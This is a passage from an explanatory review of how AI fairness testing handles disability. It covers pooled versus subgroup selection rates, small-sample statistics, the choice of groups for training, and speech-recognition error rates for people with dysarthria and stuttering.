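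Suppose instead that the employer knows who is disabled and requires equal selection rates. Disabled people make up 5% of the applicants, so one of the 20 places should go to a disabled applicant. The employer can meet this target by always choosing that person from the other 45. Trewin pointed out that a test on the whole group may therefore miss discrimination against some of its members, and that testing every possible subgroup is impractical.

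Disability labels are also hard to get. Trewin cited a lawsuit by disabled students who accused ACT, an American testing organisation, of illegally revealing their disabilities to colleges. People who have read about such cases have reason not to disclose a disability.

Trewin also considered individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar outcomes. An auditor can check this without knowing who is disabled, but somebody has to define "similar". If the definition includes the time taken on the test, the five applicants are disadvantaged again.

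Trewin's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and its contrast between disability and race or gender is one of degree, since "Asian" also covers very different people. Trewin still calls representative data an essential step and suggests building separate models for some known groups, such as deaf speakers. The argument is strongest for people with rare or multiple impairments. For a common and recognisable group, such as wheelchair users, collecting more data might help a good deal.

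### A category whose boundary moves

Even a developer with unlimited data would have to decide who counts as disabled, and Whittaker and colleagues argued in 2019 that this question has no fixed answer. Ideas about who is "able" have changed with the kinds of work that industry wanted done.

Who counts as disabled has also depended on race and gender. Whittaker and colleagues cite the historian Douglas Baynton, who showed that Americans often justified discrimination against other groups by attributing disabilities to them. Whittaker and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot just add disability as another separate axis. They also doubt that new dataset categories would ensure disabled people are represented, and fear that collecting the information would increase surveillance.

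This is in tension with another complaint in the same report, that the datasets used to train self-driving cars contain too few wheelchairs and scooters. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, the software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Whittaker and colleagues ask whether the software would have similarly misclassified a wheelchair user.

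Adding pictures of wheelchair users seems clearly worthwhile here, because a car has to recognise a person in a wheelchair but doesn't have to decide whether that person is disabled. The category's moving boundary is much less of a problem for data that only needs to include certain people and equipment than for data that needs a "disabled" label. But more pictures may not be enough. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reports simulations in which navigation software failed to recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians even after training on data that included them.

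### A fairness lens and a justice lens

Other critics objected to the aim of fairness research as well as its methods. In *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) examined two uses of computer vision, software that interprets images, in terms of both fairness and justice. For fairness, they considered whether the software works equally well for different people. For justice, they considered who gains power from the software and whether it should exist in its current form.

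Their first case is software meant to diagnose autism from children's facial expressions and repetitive movements. Its developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, and they hope to spare others a long wait. Through the fairness lens, the problem is which children get diagnosed. Doctors diagnose autism at different rates in boys and girls, and bias by race, class and region is also well established. The software may learn to recognize autism only as it appears in white boys and wrongly turn other children away from support. From this view, the obvious fix is to collect data from a more varied set of children.

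From the justice perspective, that fix could make things worse. Bennett and Keyes argue that the software would add technical authority to psychiatrists' existing authority, leaving patients with even less say, and would strengthen the idea that a formal diagnosis is the only legitimate way to be autistic. They also question whether an earlier diagnosis is always better for the child, since the label can lead to harmful therapies aimed at changing behaviour. The software would still have these effects if it worked equally well for every child.

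The second case is software that describes the world to blind people, such as apps that identify objects or faces. Developers have mostly built object recognition around white, Western, middle-class homes, so it often fails on household items common in poorer or non-Western homes, and a well-off blind person gets more from the app than a poor one. More varied training data would narrow this gap. But Bennett and Keyes object that such apps also move judgement from the user to a company's product, treat sight as the superior sense, and help make surveillance technology respectable. They conclude that designers should centre their work on disabled people who are marginalised in several ways, or risk helping only the most privileged.

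Defenders of fairness measurement can reasonably point out that the critics' own evidence of bias in autism diagnosis comes largely from comparing how often different groups, such as girls and children from ethnic minorities, received a diagnosis. And as long as support depends on a diagnosis, a girl whom the software misses goes without that support, whatever one thinks of psychiatrists' power. Bennett and Keyes partly agree, since they describe applying fairness as an improvement over doing nothing.

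Measurement could help answer some of the justice questions Bennett and Keyes raise. For example, researchers could follow children diagnosed early and late and see who does better. But measurement can't settle how much authority a diagnosis should carry. A developer could use a good fairness score to avoid that question, which seems to be the most serious danger they describe, though they don't show how often it happens. Two case studies are too few to support their claim that it is "highly dangerous" to centre fairness in conversations about disability and AI, but the studies do show that equal error rates are not enough to justify a tool.

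### When to reuse a test built for another group

Angelina Wang takes a middle position in her 2025 paper, described earlier. She would let fairness researchers keep using general methods, but proposes that anyone who applies a method built for one axis to another should explicitly justify doing so.

Some methods fail immediately when researchers apply them to a different group. One set of test sentences for language models took the stereotype that women should not work in science and engineering and applied it to Asians, who do not face it. Another common method changes the name on a text to suggest a person's race or gender. Reviewers once asked Wang to repeat a name-based analysis of race for disability, although names don't signal disability in that way.

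The problem Wang raises about heterogeneity is harder to spot, because the borrowed method still produces a number. Disabled people may have more differences than similarities, so a model that adjusts its decisions by group can overgeneralise. A lower pass mark on the timed test might make up for the minutes that the man with diabetes loses, but it would also help the deaf applicant, whom the test never put at a disadvantage. Because a figure for the whole group can hide such differences, as in Trewin's example, Wang suggests first interviewing people to learn which differences matter, then breaking down the figures to show them.

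Still, Wang thinks that reusing a simple test can bring attention to a neglected group. She gives the example of pay. Economists routinely compare women's pay with men's, and the same comparison works for disabled people. It may matter more for them. Hahn observed in 1996 that disabled people had not yet refuted the presumption that their low status came from biological inferiority. Measuring their pay the same way treats the gap as something that may be unjust.

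Wang also says that the choice of groups should depend on the purpose. Showing that a supposedly objective system discriminates may require only one axis, or even a figure combined across several. By that reasoning, a single figure for disabled applicants is enough to justify concern about a system, but it is a poor basis for declaring the system safe.

### What the harms have in common

Comparing harms across disabilities requires bringing together scattered studies, which Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (a different Wang) did in a 2025 review. They screened 423 publications from 2019 to 2023 and kept 76. Starting from an existing list of five broad types of harm, such as stereotyping, lost opportunities and poor service, they found 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 themes.

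Some harms affected disabled people broadly, while others depended closely on the impairment:

- Blind people often cannot check what an app tells them, and might hug a stranger whom it has identified as a friend.
- Deaf viewers find missing punctuation in captions more of a hindrance than misspelt words, but the standard measure of caption quality counts wrong words.
- Fingerprint readers may fail for people with tremors.
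- Software that filters abusive text is especially likely to flag terms for mental illness as toxic.
- A delivery driver with endometriosis had to keep driving bumpy routes that made her condition worse, because the platform offered no alternative.

Neither an audit of caption errors nor one of driving routes would detect both the captioning problems and the driver's. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri note that most fairness metrics concentrate on stereotyping and poor service because these are easier to measure. These metrics usually miss harms that depend on who has power over whom, such as those arising from a platform's control over its drivers.

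The review reflects gaps in the literature. Blind people appear in 23 of the 76 papers, far more than any other group, while people with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities rarely appear. In 58 of the 175 instances of harm, the source referred only to "people with disabilities", so readers can't tell which disabled people were affected. The counts also don't show how common each harm is in the world. Lost opportunities, such as a rejected job application, made up only about a tenth of the instances, which the reviewers attribute partly to searching conferences that focus on individual users.

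In a study they cite, an online form asked one participant to name their type of disability. The options didn't include depression, anxiety or panic disorder, so the participant could continue only by saying, untruthfully, that they had no disability.

### Tests for language models

Work on language models, the software behind chatbots, has begun to combine the two lines of research. Institutions may have kept them apart until now. The title of a 2025 study of 25 people who work on AI products, *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*, suggests that some companies treat accessibility as a separate job.

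General tests of bias still tend to treat disability as one item on a list. *DisaBench* (2026) gives the example of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which disability is one of nine axes. More specialised datasets focus on disability, but most cover only specific disability groups, according to *AccessEval* (2025). Its own dataset covers nine types of disability. The dataset pairs neutral questions with versions that mention a disability, to test whether the answers get worse.

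Chatbots, like a yes-or-no field, can miss the differences among disabled people. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) describes a "false homogeneity problem", in which models treat disabled users as a single category with the same cognitive needs. When a user mentions a disability, a model may simplify its answer without being asked, as if a physical or sensory impairment made text harder to understand. For example, a wheelchair user who asks about a mortgage may get a simplified explanation they don't need.

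*DisaBench* involved disability experts and had people with lived experience of disability judge the models' answers, because earlier research had found that models rate ableist remarks as less harmful than disabled people do. But lived experience is specific, so a deaf judge may know exactly what is wrong with an answer about captions and have no particular insight into one about schizophrenia.

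## What can a fairness test miss when a group is a mixture?

Trewin's example of the five rejected screen reader and magnifier users shows that a system can pass a fairness test for disabled people as a whole while still disadvantaging some of them. How much such a test can miss depends on how many people are in each subgroup.

### The pooled rate

The rate for a whole group is its pooled rate. If *s* is a subgroup's share of the group and *r* is the rate for that subgroup, the pooled rate *R* is

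R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where the shares add up to 1. In other words, it is the average of the subgroups' rates, weighted by their size.

In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 applicants who could all do the job well, and 200 of them are disabled. For simplicity, each disabled applicant has only one impairment.

| Group | Qualified applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 800 | 640 | 80% |
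| Chronic illness | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| Deaf | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Speech impairment | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All disabled applicants | 200 | 155 | 77.5% |

The disabled subgroups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their pooled selection rate is 0.6 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 25%, or 77.5%. Since every applicant is qualified, these are also true positive rates. The pooled rate is only 2.5 points below the 80% rate for non-disabled applicants. A tester who borrows the four-fifths rule would flag a rate below 64%, four-fifths of 80%, so the software passes. But it selects people with a speech impairment less than a third as often as non-disabled people.

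It would still pass if it rejected all 20 of them, with a pooled rate of 150 out of 200, or 75%. More generally, if the rest of a group does exactly as well as the comparison group, rejecting an entire subgroup lowers the ratio between the two groups' rates by that subgroup's share. The four-fifths rule therefore cannot detect the complete exclusion of a subgroup that makes up less than a fifth of the group. In Hall and colleagues' 2022 survey, only physical disability, mental illness and chronic illness were each the main disability of more than a fifth of respondents. Sensory, neurological, developmental and intellectual disabilities each fell below that share.

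The pooled rate can also improve while one subgroup does worse. Suppose a software update raises the number of selected applicants with a chronic illness from 102 to 108 and lowers the number with a speech impairment from 5 to 2. The pooled rate rises to 79% and the gap shrinks to one point. A developer who tracks only the gap would count the update as a success, although the rate for people with a speech impairment has fallen from 25% to 10%.

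Pooled rates also depend on who applies. A second employer could use the original software and also have 200 qualified disabled applicants, of whom 100 have a speech impairment, 60 are deaf and 40 have a chronic illness. If the software selects each subgroup at the same rate as before, it selects 107 of the 200, or 53.5%, and fails the four-fifths test. The first employer could be credited with fairness and the second blamed for discrimination, though they differ only in their mix of applicants.

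The gap also depends on how the form defines disability. A narrower question can widen the gap, just as the broader question narrowed it in the earlier example. Suppose the first employer removes the words "long-term health condition" from its form, and 60 of the chronically ill applicants, 51 of whom the software selects, no longer tick the box. The form now records 140 disabled applicants, of whom the software selects 104, or 74.3%. The software selects 691 of the other 860 applicants, or 80.3%. The gap has grown from 2.5 points to 6, although the software has made the same decisions about the same people. The figure for people with a speech impairment is 5 out of 20 under both definitions, which is one advantage of reporting it separately.

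If the software selected 80% of every subgroup, it would select 80% of the whole group, whatever each subgroup's share. But equal rates for subgroups don't guarantee equal rates for the whole under every measure of fairness. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) considers software that reconstructs a face from an unclear image, and measures how often the new face belongs to the same racial group as the original. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one counts as a mistake if the test separates these groups, but not if it uses the category "Asian". The paper proves that if the software can't perfectly tell the two groups apart from the unclear images, it can't have equal rates for White people, South Asians, East Asians and Asians as a whole. A tester would then have to decide whether to require equal rates for the subgroups or for Asians as a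 whole.

### Differences inside broad groups in hospital data

The invented example has an extreme subgroup, and real differences could be smaller. Some of the best evidence on their size concerns race. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could describe their race broadly, such as "Asian", or more specifically, such as "Asian - Chinese", which gave 26 specific groups within four broad ones.

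Movva and colleagues tested scores that predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed, will die or need intensive care within 12 hours, or will return to the department within three days. They measured performance on each outcome in four ways, such as the share of serious cases that the score missed. For each of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, they compared how much performance varied between the four broad groups with how much it varied, on average, between the specific groups inside a broad group. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12, and sometimes more than twice as large.

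Small groups give less reliable figures, which can make variation look larger than it is. To check for this, the researchers reduced the samples for the broad groups to the average size of the specific groups, and the same nine combinations still showed more variation within the groups. For the first two outcomes, group size also had no significant relationship with how well the models performed.

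The specific groups differed in how often each outcome happened, in their symptoms and medical histories, and in what a given symptom implied. For example, nurses score each arriving patient's urgency. If they scored everyone consistently, the same score would imply the same risk of death or intensive care for every group, but within three of the four broad groups, the risk at a given score differed between specific groups. Likewise, a long pause in the recorded interview can mean different things for different groups.

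The study covers one hospital and doesn't show how large such differences are for disability. They are probably largest where software measures speech, hearing or speed.

### When the subgroup is very small

Reporting every subgroup separately is difficult when some subgroups are small. Suppose another employer has a fifth as many applicants as the first. Only four have a speech impairment, and the software selects one of them. The selection rate is again 25%, but its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 81%.

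An exact interval leaves out true rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the software's true selection rate for people with a speech impairment were 81%, it would select one or none out of four only about 2.5% of the time, so higher rates fall outside the interval. If the true rate were 0.6%, it would select one or more only about 2.5% of the time, so lower rates fall outside too. The interval barely includes 80%, the rate for non-disabled applicants, so the result doesn't rule out equal treatment and would be a weak basis for accusing the software of discrimination. With the original 5 out of 20, the interval is about 9% to 49%, and equal treatment is no longer a plausible explanation.

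The problem gets worse when a tester looks at many small subgroups. Suppose there are ten subgroups of four people, each with a true rate of 80%. There is about a 24% chance that at least one will show a rate of 25% or less, and about an 86% chance that at least one will show 50% or less. A tester who reports the worst subgroup will therefore usually find a large gap, even when the true rates are equal.

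Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups have this flaw. These include the largest gap, the measure that Wang and colleagues used. For the variance, which measures how spread out the groups' rates are, they give the size of the error:

expected variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

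Sampling variance is the variation that comes from observing only some people. When the true rate is 80%, the typical error is 20 points for a group of four and about 5 points for a group of 60. A few tiny groups can therefore account for most of the apparent spread.

Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the sampling variance. They also correct for the variation added by the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the result. On a standard dataset about American incomes, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not. A developer who retrains a model to remove a gap that doesn't exist will probably make the model less useful to everyone.

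*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small groups. If two deaf people apply and the software rejects both, every new sample drawn from those two people also contains only rejections. The bootstrap interval for their acceptance rate is therefore 0% to 0%, which looks like certainty, while the exact 95% interval is 0% to 84%.

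Companies often don't know where to stop dividing groups. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a practitioner expanding an organisation's demographic categories said the list could reach 20 or even a hundred and that they had to set a limit. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts tend to leave out subgroups that are too small, or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging brings back the mixture problem, and leaving them out means that nobody checks how they fare. Wang notes that New York City's rules on auditing hiring software let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, people with a speech impairment are exactly 2% of the 1,000 qualified applicants, so under a similar rule for types of disability, an auditor could exclude them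 if one fewer had applied.

The 2024 paper's solution is to use a regression to estimate all the subgroups' rates together instead of calculating each one separately. This was considerably more accurate, especially for small groups, and gave reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25. But using data from other groups requires an assumption about how the small group relates to them, and the tester may not know this for a rare impairment.

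An auditor could also combine several years or several employers, if they all used the same software. Wang suggests adding qualitative evidence when a group is too small for statistics, which would be easy here because the employer could read the four transcripts. A single transcript could show that the software garbled a good answer, but not how often this fault keeps someone from getting a job.

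Fairness tests can mislead even when the subgroups are large. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal society. When the data leave some people out in a biased way, comparisons between subgroups may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about who is missing. Suppose 40 qualified people with a speech impairment begin the interview, and 20 give up when they learn that they have to speak their answers. If the software selects 16 of the remaining 20, their recorded selection rate is 80%, the same as for non-disabled applicants, even though only 40% of those who began were selected.

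### Models that use the label

In all these examples, the tester uses the disability label only to check the results. A developer may also give the label to the model as an input, expecting better predictions for the group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) found with medical data that this can make predictions worse for some people.

Researchers trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, first without information about sex and age group and then with it. The added information lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 gained most, with their error rate falling from 38.1% to 26.8%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These increases amount to about three more errors among the 123 older women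 and one more among the 49 younger men, so chance could explain much of them, although the added information also made predictions worse for both groups on separate test data.

A simple model can only use a label to add a fixed amount to the score of everyone in the group, and it gives the other inputs the same weight for everybody. In the interview software, ticking "disabled" might add five points to an applicant's score, while each second of pausing would lower it by as much as before. The size of the bonus would depend on the developer's data, and most of the disabled people in that data might have chronic illnesses and speak without long pauses. The man with diabetes would then get points he may not need, and the woman who stutters might get too few to make up for her pauses.

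Suriyakumar and colleagues also constructed a case with 101 people in which a model without sex and age makes 50 errors and a model with them makes 24. All 24 errors are on young women, whom the first model classified correctly. The second model had learned that being young and being female each raised the risk, and it couldn't represent that young women were at low risk.

A more complex model could learn to give pauses less weight whenever someone ticks the box. That would help the woman who stutters. But the box doesn't distinguish her from the man with diabetes, so if pauses are informative about him, the model's predictions about him would become less accurate.

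Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend detecting such harm by training one additional model without the label. Every group should do at least as well with the label as without it, and no group should do better by claiming to be another group. If a group fails either check, its members have a reason to conceal their membership. The test is useful for disability because many people already hesitate to disclose it. But the conditions apply to group averages. If the employer tests "disabled" as a single group, the software can pass because the 180 applicants without a speech impairment gain more than the other 20 lose.

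Setting a separate pass mark for each group causes similar trouble. To equalise the rates in the first example, the employer could lower the mark for disabled applicants until the software selects five more of them. Those five might be four people with a chronic illness and one who is deaf. The pooled rate would rise to 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the gap would disappear. The software would still select only 5 of the 20 people with a speech impairment, and the employer would have less reason to look for a problem.

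A separate pass mark for disabled applicants can also directly harm some of them. Suppose the software selects 114 of the 120 chronically ill applicants, 51 of the 60 deaf applicants and 5 of the 20 with a speech impairment. The pooled rate is then 85%, compared with 80% for non-disabled people. If the employer equalises the rates by raising the mark for disabled applicants, the ten selected disabled applicants with the lowest scores lose their places. They could easily include some of the five people with a speech impairment, whose subgroup already had by far the lowest rate.

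A pass mark doesn't change how people are ranked within a group. Movva and colleagues make the same point about adding a fixed amount for each group to patients' risk scores. If the interview software ranks a weak but fluent disabled applicant above a strong one who stutters, no single pass mark for disabled applicants can select the strong applicant without also selecting the weak one.

### Training with Asian and Pacific Islander labels

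A developer must decide which groups the model should use in training and which groups the tester should compare afterwards. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested whether the two sets of groups should match, using 2018 census survey data from California.

The researchers used two prediction tasks, one about income and one about whether a person travels for more than 20 minutes to work. Neither involved a real decision, and the researchers treated one answer as the favourable one. For each task they trained a small neural network as a baseline and five methods designed to make results fairer. One method changes how much each training example counts, and another adds a penalty for unequal treatment. A third, which they call GRY, trains a model against an auditor that checks whether the model meets the fairness requirement.

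They then changed only the racial labels. The first version put Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, the second divided them into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander", and the third divided them into more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The researchers tested every model on the finest groups, whatever labels it had trained on, and recorded the largest gap in true positive rates between any two of them. They ran each version five times with different random divisions of the data.

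Training with the finest labels sometimes gave the smallest gap, but not always, even though the test used those same labels. On the travel task, GRY trained with two groups had the best result of any method, with a largest gap of 0.03 ± 0.01, or about three percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may overfit when groups are small, or that some groups may be similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. They did not test which explanation was correct.

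The experiment probably understates the problem of small groups. Wang and colleagues had already removed any group with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 people for either answer. Many types of disability would not meet those minimums in an employer's records.

A second experiment concerned people who had chosen "Other" as their race. The researchers compared three treatments:

- **Separate** kept "Other" as its own group.
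- **Redistribute** moved each person into the racial group of whoever resembled them most in the rest of the data.
- **Ignore** left these people out of training.

For predicting employment, Separate was often the most accurate treatment for this group, which makes sense if "Other" has become close to an ethnic group. But for predicting income, Redistribute did better than Separate with two of the methods, so knowing the category's history was not enough to choose the best treatment. Two of the five methods, including GRY, can't make predictions for a group that was missing from training, so the researchers could not try Ignore with them.

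They also tested whether a model could learn about a small group from a larger one. They trained models on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and tested every model on Black women. A score of 50 was no better than guessing and 100 was perfect. For predicting income, the models scored between 75 and 77 whichever group they were trained on. For travel time, the model trained on Black women scored 67 and the one trained on white men scored 59. Training on a mixture of Black men and white women did not close that gap. In a third task, predicting public health insurance, a mixture came close to the result from Black women's own data. So whether a small group benefits from other people's data depends on the task. The same may be true when a model for people with a rare speech impairment is trained on people with a more common one.

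Wang and colleagues recommend that testers generally use the finest groups they have, show the uncertainty for small ones, and add results for the larger group. For training, they recommend that developers choose labels by combining knowledge of the situation with experiments. They expect fine labels to be useful more often for methods that set a pass mark for each group after training, because these methods learn only one or two numbers per group and so are less likely to overfit. They also warn against letting an algorithm assign people to new groups without human supervision, since it might, for instance, put a non-binary person in the wrong gender category.

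A small gap between fine-grained groups doesn't show which group is worst off. In another of their experiments, which used income data and four groups formed from race and sex, the reweighting method cut the largest gap from 13.9 points to 2.8. The group with the lowest rate of high incomes in the data still had, on average, a lower true positive rate than the group with the highest. If many employers use similar software, a small disadvantage that always falls on the same people could add up.

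The results show that developers cannot assume the finest labels are best for training, and that they can train on broad groups and still test on fine ones. The evidence is too narrow to conclude that two groups are generally better than ten, because it comes from one state, one year and a few artificial tasks, and the best score came from a single method.

### Training groups and the cause of a gap

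Three years later, a larger experiment raised the further possibility that the best groups for training have little to do with the groups in the test. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays and worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires were more common in one sex than the other in the data, and that the model had been using these objects as a shortcut to the diagnosis. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

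Alloula and colleagues built a similar flaw into four datasets, including chest X-rays, photographs of faces and online comments. In the X-ray data, the misleading clue was a pacemaker, which matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other during training but was uninformative in the test. They then tried four ways of correcting the model, using up to 15 groupings of the training data.

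Training with the groups that showed the gap, such as men and women, made overall performance worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping people by both the misleading clue and the correct answer worked much better. Averaged over two of the methods, accuracy for the worse-off group was 70.5% without correction, 69.4% with groups based on the gap, and 77.9% with groups based on the clue. Dividing groups more finely made no significant difference, perhaps because these methods are designed to handle many groups.

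This suggests that the employer should first find out why the software fails. If the cause is bad transcription, the developer could group training examples by whether the software transcribed the answer accurately. This might help the woman who stutters more than a "disabled" label would, and nobody would have to disclose an impairment. It might also help people with strong accents. Alloula and colleagues don't recommend changing the groups in the test, so the employer would still need to check the results for people with different disabilities.

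Their approach is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because they created the gap themselves and developers usually don't know what caused theirs. They also studied only misleading shortcuts, not other causes such as groups with too little data. There is also reason to be careful about merging groups. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) tested AI models that classify images of skin conditions. Combining two lighter skin-tone groups into one worsened performance for some groups, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

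None of these experiments divided disability into types, and no later study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' training experiment with different disabilities. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), which examined 36 datasets and 233 experiments, discusses disability among the identities that fairness research neglects. It notes that American law strictly limits what employers can ask about disability, and argues that fairness methods tend to oversimplify disability.

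Researchers could start with existing data. The census survey that Wang and colleagues used has six separate disability questions, so researchers could train the same models with either one disability group or separate groups for difficulties such as hearing, seeing and walking, then test both versions on the separate groups. Many people would belong to several groups, so the researchers would have to either count them more than once or create even smaller groups for combinations of difficulties. None of the six questions covers speech, so the experiment would not show how the models treat applicants who stutter.

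## Do AI systems treat people with different disabilities differently?

Researchers have tested several kinds of AI system on people with different disabilities, or on text and images about them. The most detailed results are for speech recognition, which the interview software in the earlier example uses to transcribe applicants' answers.

### Mild and severe speech impairments

Much of this research is about dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, which can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Good systems have a rate below 5% on typical speech.

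*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial transcription services on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Their dysarthria was caused by cerebral palsy or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The table shows the word error rates of three of the services.

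| Dysarthria | Recordings | AssemblyAI | Whisper | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 195 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Moderate | 253 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Severe | 284 | 51.8% | 52.9% | 60.1% |
| All, weighted by recordings | 732 | 26.8% | 27.1% | 29.7% |

The averages in the last row are misleading because no group had an error rate close to them. People with mild dysarthria got transcripts about as accurate as anyone's, while people with severe dysarthria got more than one error for every two words. The average also depends on who is in the sample, like the pooled selection rates described earlier. If 80% of the recordings had come from people with mild dysarthria and 10% from each of the other groups, AssemblyAI's average would have been about 8%.

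The most accurate transcription service depended on how severe a speaker's dysarthria was. An employer who tested only speakers with mild dysarthria would choose GPT-4o, but on severe dysarthria it made about eight more errors per hundred words than AssemblyAI. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models, and they sometimes made transcripts of milder dysarthria worse.

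Severity doesn't fully predict the error rate either. Averaged over the eight services, the error rate was 49.3% for one person with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another. These figures are rough, since only two of the eight speakers had mild dysarthria and the severity labels did not come from a standard clinical assessment.

### How far the gap has closed

The gap used to be large for dysarthric speakers in general. The speakers with mild dysarthria in *Benchmarking* probably would not have gotten such good transcripts a few years earlier. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) reported that one system had a word error rate of 61.9% on dysarthric speech and 6.6% on healthy speech. Recognition of dysarthric speech also improved more slowly. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the lowest error rates for dysarthric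 speech fell by a factor of three between 2008 and 2023, while those for typical speech fell by a factor of five.

One reason was a shortage of recordings, which the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois set out to fix. Zheng and colleagues describe a competition that used about 415 hours of its recordings, from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or a stroke. A standard version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 17.8% on the final test, compared with 8.1% for the winning team's system.

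That 8.1% mostly reflects people with Parkinson's, who supplied about three-quarters of the recordings. The organisers gave separate results only for Parkinson's and ALS because the test included too few people with the other three conditions. Whisper's error rate was 17.1% for Parkinson's and 16.9% for ALS. Both are below its overall rate of 17.8%, so the error rate for the remaining speakers must have been higher, but the competition's results don't show which of the three groups had the highest.

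Error rates differed less between the two diseases than between people with the same disease. Averaged by speaker, the winning system's error rate was 9.6% for Parkinson's and 5.1% for ALS. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average, was 14 points among people with Parkinson's, so the system evidently worked very badly for a few of them.

Severity affects these averages too. Speech therapists rated many of the recordings for how hard they were to understand, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that most ratings were at the mildest of seven levels. A low average on these data is therefore weak evidence about people whose speech is hard to follow.

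Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 newer systems on the project's recordings. Without extra training, the best had an error rate of 13.4%. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, cut another model's rate from 13.9% to 6.7% for speakers it had not been trained on, so the average gap with typical speech has become quite small. But before fine-tuning, every model made many more errors for speakers with more severe dysarthria, and the increase was steepest for people with cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. The comparison left out people who had had a stroke, because their recordings lacked the necessary ratings.

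A speech recognition system trained on dysarthria from one cause may not work well on dysarthria from another. Singh and Wang (2025), in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, trained a system on the speech of people with Parkinson's, then tested it on the collection that Alsayegh and Masood used, which contains speech from people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The error rate was 39.6%. Many of those speakers had severe dysarthria, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a new cause from that of severity.

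Moure and colleagues added speakers' diagnoses and clinicians' descriptions of their speech to the instructions for ten speech recognition models, and the transcripts stayed about the same or got worse. A wrong diagnosis was no worse than the right one. On average, the full clinical description raised the error rate by 4.2 points for people with Down syndrome and 2.9 points for people with cerebral palsy. Fine-tuning removed this harm. Clinical details then helped mainly with the recordings that were hardest to transcribe, so this difficulty mattered more than the diagnosis itself.

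Developers can also tune a system to one person's voice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes earlier work at Google in which this substantially reduced errors. Tuning would suit someone who uses voice control every day, but a job applicant who uses interview software once would have to record many sentences first, and those recordings would reveal a health condition to the employer.

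Most of this progress is in English. *CANDOR* (2026), a collection of dysarthric speech in 17 languages, cites a review of 48 collections for speech and language disorders in which each non-English language appeared in only one. *CANDOR* includes 194 people who speak Akan, Ga, Luganda, Swahili, Tamil or Slovak. Qwen3-ASR, the system it used for comparison, doesn't support any of these six languages, though a version of it had the lowest error rate in Moure and colleagues' English test.

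### People who stutter

Results for people with dysarthria don't show how well speech recognition works for an applicant who stutters. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five types of stuttering (blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections) and explains that each causes different problems for speech recognition. A single error rate for "people who stutter" therefore also averages over these different problems.

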